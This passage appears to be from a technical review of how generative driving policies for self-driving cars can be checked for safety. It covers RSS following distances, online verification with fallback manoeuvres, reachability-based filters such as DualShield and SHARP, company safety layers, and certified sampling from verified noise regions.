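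The main argument for checking every plan from outside is that a checker is much smaller than a driving policy, and so easier to verify. A driving network has millions of parameters, and a useful theorem about it would have to cover every scene it might encounter. A checker can consist of a few formulas for braking and swerving, and its proof covers every plan that any policy could generate. If a diffusion model occasionally generates a path through a bollard, a working checker rejects that plan.

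The proof of the checker also remains valid when developers retrain or otherwise change the policy, as long as nobody changes the checker. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that this is not true of evidence from test driving. Changing even one line of the planning software may introduce a new failure, so the test miles have to start again from zero.

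### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims for a car that never causes a crash. It doesn't promise that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the cars around it swerve into it, and the only way to avoid ever being boxed in is to stay parked. RSS formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

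The first rule needs a safe following distance. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The car behind takes a response time $\rho$ to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until it stops. If the rear car's speed is $v_r$ and the front car's is $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

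$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. If the front car is stationary and the response time is zero, the formula reduces to the stopping distance in the earlier braking example.

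Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² in that time, and a front car that brakes at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 40.4 \text{ metres}$$

If it brakes at 8 m/s², the third term halves and the distance falls to 12.8 metres. The half-the-speed rule of thumb gives 36 metres. The assumption about the front car matters too:

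| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Up to 10 m/s² | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 45.4 m | 65.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 27.0 m | 47.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 17.8 m | 37.8 m |

The last column amounts to assuming that the car in front could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this most cautious choice because traffic could not flow normally with such large gaps. They want regulators to set the limits, but any finite limit leaves some risk. If the rear car follows at 40.4 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car can need 5 metres more than it has to stop, and hit the front car at about 6 m/s.

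RSS also defines how the car must respond when the gap becomes too small. During the response time, the car may accelerate at no more than the assumed rate. After that, it must brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is unsafe.

The proof that this works is by induction. Suppose the gap is safe now. Before the rear car can hit the one in front, the gap has to shrink past the safe distance. By definition, that distance leaves enough room to respond and brake, even if the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The episode therefore ends without a collision, because either the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. In both cases, the next stretch of driving starts from a safe gap, so the same argument applies.

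A busy road adds little difficulty. Each nearby car puts an upper limit on the acceleration, and keeping to the lowest limit satisfies them all. This works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at once.

When two cars face each other in one lane, both must be able to stop, and the car on the wrong side must brake harder. In the parked van example, suppose the car pulling out and the oncoming car both travel at 10 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before. If the oncoming car brakes at 3 m/s² and the car pulling out brakes at 6 m/s², they need a gap of about 41 metres.

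RSS places no requirements on how a car chooses its manoeuvres. *Vision Zero* (2019) says RSS was originally meant as a "safety seal" on a self-driving car's decisions, and it could be applied to a generative policy as to any other. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that the RSS rules for driving along a lane prevent collisions. The translation from the formal model to Python code preserves the proof, and monitors derived from the model detect when a simulated car behaves in a way the model doesn't allow.

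### A plan with a verified way out

RSS assumes specific behavior from the car in front. Online verification instead computes everything other road users could lawfully do and checks each plan against all of it while the car is driving. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated an early version on a test vehicle. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a safety layer for existing planners. The layer's specification is legal safety, meaning the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules.

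The range of positions another car could lawfully reach grows quickly with time. If the car can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², its possible positions span 5 metres after one second and 20 metres after two. Over several seconds, these regions can cover most of the road ahead, and a checker that required the whole plan to avoid them would reject almost every plan in dense traffic.

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a way round this. The car needs to be sure only of the first part of the plan, provided it has an escape from the end of that part. Their system repeats four steps:

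1. It predicts the regions that other road users could reach by driving or walking lawfully.
2. It finds the last point on the proposed plan from which the car can still reach safety.
3. From that point, it plans a fallback manoeuvre that avoids all the predicted regions. It tries braking first, then swerving into a neighbouring lane.
4. If it finds a fallback, the car follows the plan with the fallback attached. If not, the car continues with the last verified plan, including the fallback at its end.

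The fallback must end inside the safe set, for example with the car stopped in a suitable place. Computing the whole safe set is too slow, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller one that is quick to compute. It contains the states in which the car has enough room either to brake behind the vehicle ahead or to swerve around it. Leaving out some safe states can make the checker reject a harmless plan, but can't make the checker accept a dangerous one.

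Safety again follows by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each later cycle, it either receives a new verified plan or still has the old one, so it stays safe even if the computer runs out of time or fails to find a fallback. The policy can propose any plan, and the worst outcome is that the car carries out the fallback.

In the braking example, the car travels at 15 m/s and has 6.25 metres more than its stopping distance. This method lets the policy hold that speed for another 0.42 seconds before the car brakes at the full 6 m/s². The barrier filter with a decay rate of 1 per second would have begun braking immediately, at 3.5 m/s². Pek and Althoff designed their method to intervene as late as possible, because system designers usually want that from a safety layer. Late intervention leaves the policy in control for longer, but passengers may feel a harder stop.

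They tested the method in 127 drives with a BMW 7-series, some using a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one drive, the planner accelerated towards a foam dummy of a car at about 10 m/s, and the fallback stopped the BMW just in front of it. In others, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a car that cut in, and into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian. The BMW stayed safe in every drive. The drives are good evidence that a real car can follow the fallback manoeuvres, but weaker evidence about perception, because the car that cut in existed only in the BMW's computer and the team also simulated the movement of the foam pedestrian.

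A checker that interrupts constantly would be useless, so Pek and Althoff also measured how often it would step in. They recorded a person driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich in afternoon traffic and later ran the checker on the recordings. On the drive with the most interventions, it verified 6,056 of 6,157 attempts, or 98.4 per cent. Their percentages imply these causes for the other 101:

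| Cause | Number | Was intervention justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Uncertain information about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Failure of the optimisation software | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | No |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent. Most of the unjustified cases look fixable with better maps, traffic rules and software. But a human driver chose every manoeuvre, so unjustified interventions could be more or less frequent with a generative policy. The other traffic was also recorded, so it couldn't react to the braking.

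Pek and colleagues reported that their safety layer let only safe plans through in critical city scenes recorded from real traffic, even when the planner had no information about other road users. In the Technical University of Munich's press release *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff adds that the layer did not make the simulated car drive worse.

Pek and Althoff argue that RSS can't give strong guarantees, because other people may not follow its common-sense rules. Their own guarantee similarly relies on other people driving lawfully, although their method can adjust its prediction when it detects that a particular driver is misbehaving. Their treatment of braking is more complete in that it includes a separate formula for cases where the rear car brakes harder than the front car can. The RSS formula assumes that this doesn't happen. If the front car in the earlier example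 could brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car braked at 8 m/s², the RSS formula would give a safe distance of zero. The rear car would actually need almost 2 metres, because it gets closer to the front car before it reacts.

### Choosing among many sampled plans

Online verification needs only one plan per cycle, but a generative policy can supply many. In a third design, the policy samples a batch of plans, and the system discards those that fail the check and executes the best of the rest. If all of them fail, the car carries out its stored fallback.

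Selection suits a multimodal policy because it leaves the chosen plan as the policy produced it. If pulling out from behind the van is unsafe, the checker can discard the plans that do so and keep one that waits. Changing one manoeuvre into the other could instead produce a path between the two.

However, the batch must contain an acceptable plan. If each sample independently has a probability $p$ of passing, the chance that at least one of $N$ samples passes is $1-(1-p)^N$. Suppose the policy waits behind the van in 10 per cent of its samples. A batch of 20 then includes a waiting plan 88 per cent of the time, and a batch of 100 almost always does. If the policy waits in only 1 per cent of its samples, these chances fall to 18 and 63 per cent. Sampling more doesn't help a policy that can no longer produce the manoeuvre, or one that produces a single plan per scene, as Ceresini and colleagues'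 does.

The fallback also deals with changing sides halfway. If every accepted plan has a verified fallback, a car that keeps switching sides may still drift towards the bollard, but it brakes while it has room to stop. The proof doesn't depend on which plan the car chooses in each cycle.

Checking a whole batch takes time. In Pek and Althoff's recorded drives, predicting the other road users took about 20 milliseconds and planning a fallback took 16. Every candidate can use the same prediction, but planning fallbacks for 20 candidates one after another would still bring the total to about 340 milliseconds. A designer could run the checks in parallel, or rank the plans and stop at the first one that passes.

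Several generative planners, including DiffusionDrive and RAPiD, already choose among samples, but they use learned scores and pick the best plan even if every plan is bad. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues come closer to selecting plans with a proved check. Their planner considers instructions such as "follow the car in front" or "overtake that car on your left", which keeps the number of trajectories to inspect below 10,000, and RSS limits what the car may do. However, the candidates come from a designed vocabulary rather than a generative model.

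A larger batch is harmless only if the checker never accepts an unsafe plan. Suppose a learned checker wrongly accepts one unsafe plan in 1,000, and all 100 plans in a batch are unsafe. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 9.5 per cent. A checker proved to reject every unsafe plan would reject all 100 as long as the proof's assumptions held.

### What companies say about their safety layers

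Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, checks its generative policy's plans from outside. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces trajectories and a separate validation layer in the car that verifies them. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), also from Waymo, describes the layer as independent. The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the plan breaks a limit or risks a collision.

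Waymo presents this layer as a reason not to rely on one network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says that such systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies pursuing them. It also notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

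Waymo calls its layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Unlike Pek and Althoff's checker, the layer is not proved, and Waymo's description of it contains no mathematical specification or proof. How much anyone could prove about it depends on which parts are learned. If fixed formulas test each plan against learned predictions of other people's movements, a proof could cover the formulas but not the predictions. If a network decides whether a plan breaks a rule, the proof would have to cover that network, a difficulty an outside checker was supposed to avoid.

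A learned checker can still prevent many crashes. If it catches 999 of every 1,000 dangerous plans, those plans reach the road a thousand times less often. But that catch rate has to be measured in testing, and it may change when the policy starts making different mistakes. The layer also has not prevented every violation. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

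*Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which sells a safety system called Halos to companies that build automated cars, describes pairing its learned driving model, Alpamayo, with independent safety checks. In a blog post about robotaxis, NVIDIA says its guardrails are deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking. Such functions would be easier to prove correct than a learned judge. But "deterministic" means only that the same input always gives the same output, so a deterministic rule can still be consistently wrong.

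NVIDIA also points to its operating system's compliance with ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics and software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that this is not enough, because a computer can work as designed and still steer the car into a lorry if its design leads to a bad driving decision.

Mobileye still uses RSS, which the company's 2025 account of its system describes as encoding safety principles that a network does not need to learn. But its engineers don't treat the proof as sufficient. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires that the whole system fail no more often than human drivers do and that it eliminate unreasonable risk.

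The word "unreasonable" matters because a driving policy can be too cautious. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars, where a child on a fast electric bike might shoot out at any moment. A car could always stop in time only if it crawled along, which would block the street. The company therefore accepts some risk, as human drivers do, and tries to be open about how much.

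### When the checker cannot see the obstacle

All these designs depend on information about what is on the road. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the checker, like BridgeGuard, will approve a path that would hit the cyclist.

Separating the checker from the policy doesn't help if both use the same perception. In the architecture Waymo described in 2025, a component called the World Decoder uses information from the same two encoders to generate the car's trajectories and to produce the signals for validating them. Waymo was describing the large model it uses to train the smaller ones in its cars, but it designs the onboard system to mirror that structure. An error in an encoder could therefore produce a bad plan and hide the reason for rejecting it.

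A checker can allow for known uncertainty. Pek and Althoff's prediction takes measurement errors into account, and uncertain surroundings caused 18 of the justified interventions on their recorded drive. But this does not protect against an object that the sensors never report.

The usual remedy is a second, independent way to detect objects. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require at least two separate subsystems that can detect any object, and aim for no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving. If each subsystem failed independently about once in 32,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could test each failure rate with far less than a billion hours of driving data.

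The calculation depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose each of two detectors misses one obstacle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors fail together once in 100 million encounters. If 1 per cent of one detector's misses occur in conditions where the other detector also fails, such as thick fog, they fail together about once in a million encounters, a hundred times as often.

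Independent detectors can also disagree. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond" / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that if a car brakes whenever any one of its camera, radar or lidar systems calls for it, unnecessary braking becomes three times as likely. Mobileye's alternative has a primary system, a fallback system and a guardian that checks whether the primary's output is valid. The guardian switches to the fallback if only the primary fails, and if only the guardian fails, the car still follows a sound output from one of the other two systems. At least two of the three must therefore fail before the car does something dangerous.

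Independent perception is easier to arrange for some rules than for others. To check a plan for collisions, a checker mostly needs data on where solid objects are and how they are moving, which lidar can measure without identifying the objects. Closed lanes and police officers' hand signals are harder because the checker has to interpret the cones or the gesture. Waymo uses vision-language models, large networks trained on images and text, to help interpret such scenes. A checker that relied on a similar network could misinterpret a scene in the same way as the policy, even if it had its own cameras.

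## The view that the planner should anticipate its safety filter

An external safety filter can keep a car safe and still make it drive badly. If the planner ignores the filter, it keeps proposing manoeuvres that the filter overrides, and the car brakes or swerves when a slightly different plan would have needed no correction. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, describe an automated car overtaking a distracted driver who drifts between lanes. The car collides if it has no safety filter, and if it has one that the planner ignores, it stays safe through repeated emergency manoeuvres. When the planner predicts the overrides, the car stays behind the other driver and passes when there is room.

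This approach is known as filter-aware planning. The filter still provides the guarantee, but the planner is designed so that the filter rarely has to intervene. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a diffusion planner. It computes in advance a function that measures how safe each arrangement of two cars is, then uses that function both to steer the denoising and to filter the command that the car executes.

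### A worst-case game between two cars

The function comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats an encounter between two cars as a game. The automated car tries to keep the smallest distance between them as large as possible, and the other car tries to make it as small as possible. The value of a situation is the result when both play perfectly:

$$V(x_r) = \max_{\text{automated car}}\ \min_{\text{other car}}\ \Big(\min_{0\le s\le T}\ \ell\big(x_r(s)\big)\Big)$$

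The relative state $x_r$ contains the other car's position and heading as seen from the automated car, and both speeds. The function $\ell$ is positive when the cars are apart and zero or negative when they collide, and $T$ is the lookahead. If the value is positive, the automated car can avoid a collision for the next $T$ seconds, whatever the other driver does within assumed limits. If it is zero or negative, the other driver can force a collision.

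Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, 12 metres apart. The front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the automated car behind it at 6 m/s². The worst the front driver can do is brake fully, and the automated car's best response is to do the same. The front car stops after 25 metres and the rear car after 33.3, which leaves a gap of 3.7 metres. This gap is the value of the game, provided the lookahead lasts until both cars have stopped. The game assumes that the automated car responds instantly. A half-second delay would use up another 10 metres and lower the value to −6.3.

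When the cars can also steer, there is no simple formula, so a computer works backwards from the end of the game. With no time left, the value is just $\ell$. Adding a short time $\delta$ to the lookahead gives

$$V_{T+\delta}(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{u_h}\, V_T(x')\Big\}$$

where $u$ and $u_h$ are the two cars' commands and $x'$ is the state they lead to after $\delta$. The computer repeats this for every entry in a large table of relative states. Yang and colleagues used a table with about 41 million entries, which took three hours to fill. The car then only has to look values up.

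Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, prefer this reachability game to predicting everywhere the other car could go, because a plan that has to avoid the whole predicted region doesn't allow for the automated car's ability to react later. The game rules out only the states in which no reaction would help.

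### One value function, used twice

DualShield's planner generates 50 pairs of turning rate and acceleration, covering five seconds. A model of the car converts them into a trajectory, so every plan obeys the modelled physics. There is no trained network. The designers write a cost $J$ and sample command sequences $\mathbf{u}$ from

$$p(\mathbf{u}) \;\propto\; e^{-J(\mathbf{u})/\lambda}$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ favours low-cost plans more strongly. At each denoising step, the computer draws 2,000 variations on the current sequence, simulates them, and moves towards their average, weighted by $e^{-J/\lambda}$. The variations become more alike as the noise level falls, so a wide search gradually settles on one manoeuvre.

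The value function first enters as a penalty:

$$J = J_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_s \sum_k \gamma\,\max(-V_k,\,0)$$

Here $J_{\text{perf}}$ measures how well the plan performs the driving task, and $V_k$ is the lowest value across nearby cars at step $k$. The penalty is zero while that value is positive and increases as the plan goes deeper into unsafe states.

This is a soft penalty, and possibly a weak one. In the experiments, $\ell$ for another car is the squared distance in metres minus 0.36, so the value cannot fall below −0.36. The chosen weights ($\gamma = 10$, $\lambda_s = 1$) therefore limit the penalty to 3.6 per step. At the start of the test manoeuvre, a U-turn, the goal-tracking cost is about 89 per step before its weight is applied. Unless that weight is small, finishing the turn a tenth of a second sooner can outweigh two dozen steps in unsafe states. Yang and colleagues acknowledge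 that the planner may trade some safety for performance, and they rely on the filter to prevent this.

The filter takes the first command in the plan and finds the closest command that satisfies, for every nearby car,

$$\nabla V\cdot\big(f_0 + G_A u\big) + \min_{u_h}\ \nabla V\cdot G_B u_h \;\ge\; -\alpha(V)$$

The term $f_0$ describes the relative motion if neither driver steers or accelerates, while $G_A$ and $G_B$ describe the effects of commands from the automated car and the other car. This is the barrier program from the braking example, with an extra term for the worst thing the other driver could do at that moment.

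The filter is based on control barrier-value functions, which *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced to combine two older methods. Reachability analysis finds the largest possible safe set, but filters based on it tend to do nothing until the system reaches the edge of that set, then switch abruptly to full avoidance. Ordinary barrier functions intervene smoothly, but there is no general method for finding one.

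Choi and colleagues redefined the game's result as the smallest future value of $e^{\gamma s}\,\ell$, where $s$ is the time from now and $\gamma$ is a decay rate. The exponential factor doesn't change the sign of $\ell$, so the safe set stays the same, but the cars may now approach each other at a limited rate. Wherever the new value function has a gradient, the resulting filter permits at least one command, even with limits on steering and braking. DualShield keeps the ordinary value function and adds the decay afterwards, through $\alpha$.

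### The U-turn simulation

Yang and colleagues tested DualShield in a quarter-scale simulation with cars 1 metre long and lanes 1.5 metres wide. The automated car had to make a U-turn and merge into a lane with two other cars, which started at 0.5 to 2 m/s. A cooperative driver gave way, an oblivious driver kept a constant speed, and an adversarial driver accelerated as hard as possible to get there first. The planners always predicted that the other cars would keep a constant speed, so their predictions were often wrong.

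The team compared DualShield with three other planners. The first was the same kind of diffusion planner with a distance-based penalty and no filter. The second was standard predictive control, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over the next few seconds. The third, from *DualGuard MPPI* (Borquez, Raus and colleagues, 2025), averages random variations on its previous plan and uses a reachability value function to filter both the variations and the final command.

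| | Unfiltered diffusion | Predictive control | DualGuard-MPPI | DualShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Collisions | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest distance (m) | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Time to complete (s) | 4.3 | none completed | 7.39 | 4.7 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 3.10 | 0.10 | 6.40 | 2.78 |
| Planning time per step (s) | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.78 |

DualShield took only 0.4 seconds longer than unfiltered diffusion, which crashed when an adversarial driver sped up. Predictive control was safe but got stuck before completing the turn.

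The 100 trials were ten repetitions of each of ten traffic configurations, so they were not fully independent. If they had been, zero collisions would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But all the success and collision rates are multiples of 10 per cent, which is what would happen if the repetitions of each configuration always ended the same way. In that case there would be only ten independent results, zero collisions would be compatible with a rate of up to 26 per cent, and all of unfiltered diffusion's crashes could come from a single configuration.

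### Gaps in the formal guarantee

Yang and colleagues describe DualShield's filter as formal, but several details of the system weaken the guarantee.

The filter includes a slack variable, which lets it break the safety condition for a very large penalty, so it always returns a command. Suppose the car in the braking example is travelling at 15 m/s, 18 metres behind the stopped car, and needs 18.75 metres to stop. No command satisfies the condition, so a filter with slack chooses full braking, and the car hits the stopped car at 3 m/s. Full braking is sensible here, but the safety proof no longer applies.

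The values also cover only two cars at a time. A stopped car ahead might require braking at 3.5 m/s² or more while a fast car behind allows at most 2 m/s², and no command satisfies both. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (Wang, Leung and Pavone, 2020) describes a similar problem, in which a car surrounded by others cannot escape if they all close in. A joint value function for three cars would solve this, but at DualShield's resolution its table would need about $2\times10^{14}$ entries.

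The one-second lookahead is harder to reconcile with a lasting guarantee, because a situation can be safe for the next second and still lead to an unavoidable crash later. In the braking example, a car at 15 m/s covers 12 metres in its first second of full braking. With a one-second lookahead, the value at a gap of 18 metres is therefore +6, although the car can no longer stop in time.

Restarting the lookahead at every step does not necessarily help. Suppose the filter uses this one-second value with a decay rate of 2 per second, and the policy keeps proposing constant speed. The filter starts braking only when the gap is 19.5 metres. The required braking reaches the full 6 m/s² a third of a second later, but by then the car needs 16.0 metres to stop and has only 14.8, so it hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. The original barrier prevents a crash at the same decay rate because it accounts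 for the whole stopping distance.

Choi and colleagues include a term for the time remaining, which makes their filter valid up to a fixed deadline. DualShield's condition omits this term. The omission may matter little in the U-turn test, where the automated car starts at 0.5 m/s and can stop in half a second, but the other cars can be much faster. A longer lookahead does not always solve the problem. Leung and colleagues point out that if the other car is more capable, the set of unsafe states may keep growing as the lookahead gets longer.

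DualShield also assumes that other drivers turn at no more than 10 degrees per second, while the automated car can turn at 60. At 2 m/s, a car turning at 10 degrees per second moves 0.17 metres sideways in one second, while a car turning at 60 moves 0.95 metres, almost two-thirds of a lane. The guarantee does not cover a swerve that sharp, and the simulation did not test one, since even the adversarial drivers only accelerated.

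Finally, planning took 0.78 seconds per step, while the simulation needed a new command every 0.1 seconds. A car moving at 2 m/s would travel about 1.6 metres during one planning step. The team attributes the delay to the number of value look-ups, about a million per plan when there are two other cars.

This problem looks fixable. Borquez and colleagues used a laptop with a graphics processor to generate and filter 1,000 sampled trajectories in 2.5 milliseconds and to drive a small radio-controlled car at 50 updates a second. A filter can also run more often than the planner. Leung and colleagues updated their plans three times a second and their safety controller 100 times a second.

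They ran that controller on a full-sized car, at an average of about 8 m/s, in a manoeuvre where two side-by-side cars had to swap lanes. The other car was either a simulated one steered by a person with a joystick or a small radio-controlled car. The controller avoided collisions when the other car swerved carelessly towards it. However, the value sometimes fell below zero, which should not happen in theory. The team attributes this to differences between the real car and the model. An earlier version of the work, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle* (2018), concedes that guaranteeing absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic.

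### How much anticipation helps

The DualShield comparison includes no version with only the penalty or only the filter, so it cannot show how much each contributes. Wang and colleagues tested the two separately, using a conventional planner in a highway simulation. They rewarded the planner for high speed and made it weave through 100 other cars. In some versions, they added the reachability value to the planner's reward, used it in a filter, or did both. They based the value on the RSS safe distances, with a lookahead of three seconds.

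| Value in planner's reward | Filter | Time with collision at least 3 s away | Mean speed (m/s) | Time filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50.2% | 28.1 | 0% |
| Yes | No | 95.6% | 22.6 | 0% |
| No | Yes | 99.9% | 21.0 | 63.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 99.9% | 22.0 | 18.1% |

The measure in the third column assumes that both cars keep their current speeds. With the filter in place, adding the value to the reward did not change this measure, but it reduced interventions by more than two-thirds and let the car drive slightly faster. The car also accelerated and braked less sharply, averaging 1.2 m/s² instead of 3.5 m/s². This is good evidence that a planner and filter work better when they share a definition of safety, although the other cars followed simple traffic models.

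SHARP predicts the filter's interventions more directly than DualShield, whose penalty discourages unsafe states but does not predict what the filter would do in them. SHARP builds a tree of possible futures for the other driver and checks where the filter would override the plan. It then accounts for those overrides when choosing commands, so from the start it disfavours manoeuvres that would probably end in emergency braking.

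Hu and colleagues tested SHARP in simulated overtaking and at a junction, each with 50 recorded trajectories of human drivers from Waymo's open dataset. It performed at least 16 per cent better on average than a planner that used the same predictions and filter but only penalised getting too close, and it triggered the filter less often. Solving each planning problem took 60 milliseconds on average. The recorded drivers could not react to the automated car, but SHARP also did better in a test with a simulated driver who could. The method handles one other road user at a time, and the team says extending it to several in real time needs more work.

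Filtering sampled trajectories can be a better way to account for the safety filter during planning than penalising unsafe states. Borquez and colleagues had a simulated vehicle cross an area with 40 obstacles. When they penalised unsafe states and filtered only the final command, the vehicle reached its goal in 74 per cent of 100 episodes. When they filtered every sampled trajectory as well, it succeeded in 99 per cent. All the failures were timeouts rather than collisions. A penalty gives unsafe samples little influence on the plan, whereas filtering makes them safe so that they can still contribute.

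This is the reverse of the U-turn result, where DualShield's penalty and final filter did better than DualGuard's filtered samples. The search method may explain the difference. DualGuard explores small variations on its previous plan, while DualShield's denoising can start with a much wider search. Testing a diffusion planner with filtered samples would help separate the effect of the search method from that of filtering, but neither team did this.

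### What would change with a learned policy

DualShield does not use a learned driving policy. For the U-turn, it uses hand-tuned costs for reaching the target lane, facing the right way and staying on the road. This lets the planner adapt to new obstacles without retraining, but a different driving task would need different costs. A policy trained on human driving could cover many more situations, and the value function could still guide it as a cost added during denoising. That cost would then have to compete with the learned distribution, as in the parked van example.

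A learned score could also produce plans that fall between two good modes, which Aithal and colleagues traced to the network's smoothing of the score. DualShield has no network to smooth the score, because it estimates the score directly from its cost function, although 2,000 samples give only an approximation. A learned planner would probably propose more of these in-between plans, so the filter would have more to correct.

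However, planning might become faster, because a trained network can estimate the score in one pass, without simulating 2,000 command sequences at every denoising step. With two other cars, denoising 20 candidates of eight waypoints each in two steps would need only 640 value look-ups.

The filter could stay the same because it needs only a proposed command and the states of the nearby cars, but its guarantee would still have the same gaps. A policy that outputs waypoints would first need a controller to convert them into turning rates and accelerations.

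## The view that the generator itself should be certified

A safety filter is needed only because the policy can propose unsafe plans. If every plan the policy could sample were safe, the car could execute any of them unchanged, with no risk that a correction would push a good manoeuvre to the wrong side of an obstacle. Some researchers therefore try to prove properties of the generator itself, either by analysing the network's weights to show which inputs lead to acceptable plans, or by measuring its errors on recorded examples to put an upper bound on how often it goes badly wrong.

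### A driving rule in signal temporal logic

*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Hosseini et al., 2025) presents a method that restricts a trained generator's random input so that every plan the generator produces obeys a given rule. The method does not require retraining the network.

They write the rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about quantities that change over time. The basic statements are inequalities, such as "the distance to the van is more than 1 metre". Designers combine them with "and", "not" and operators for time. The operator $\Box_{[0,4]}$ means "at every moment in the next four seconds", and $\Diamond_{[0,4]}$ means "at some moment in the next four seconds". A rule for passing a parked van could be

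$$\varphi = \Box_{[0,4]}\,(d > 1)\ \wedge\ \Diamond_{[0,4]}\,(p > 0)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the van in metres and $p$ is how far the car has got past it, which is negative at first. The second half requires progress, so a car that waits behind the van breaks this rule. Writing real traffic law this way is much harder.

STL also gives each plan a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the plan obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. For this rule the score is

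$$R = \min\Big(\min_t\,\big(d(t)-1\big),\ \max_t\, p(t)\Big)$$

A plan that comes within 1.3 metres of the van and finishes 6 metres past it scores 0.3. If it came within 0.8 metres, it would score −0.2. Because the score changes gradually, a computer can follow its gradient towards better plans.

### Sampling only from verified noise

Giacomarra and colleagues use a deterministic form of denoising, so the starting noise $z$ fully determines the plan. They then look for regions of noise that lead only to acceptable plans:

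1. Draw some noise at random and adjust it by following the gradient until the plan has a high robustness score.
2. Put a small box around that point, in which each coordinate can vary by 0.01 in either direction.
3. Run a neural-network verifier, a program that computes limits on the network's output for all the inputs in the box at once.
4. If the limits show that every plan obeys the rule, extend the box by 0.005 in each direction and check again. Keep the largest box that passes.
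5. Repeat from other random points, keeping only boxes that do not overlap.

The certified generator draws its noise from the original Gaussian distribution $p$, restricted to the union $B$ of these boxes:

$$p_\varphi(z) = \frac{p(z)}{p(B)} \ \text{ for } z \in B, \qquad p_\varphi(z) = 0 \ \text{ elsewhere}$$

This also removes the minimum crash probability in the bollard example, since that minimum applies only to noise from a single Gaussian. With one box for each side, the generator never draws values between the boxes.

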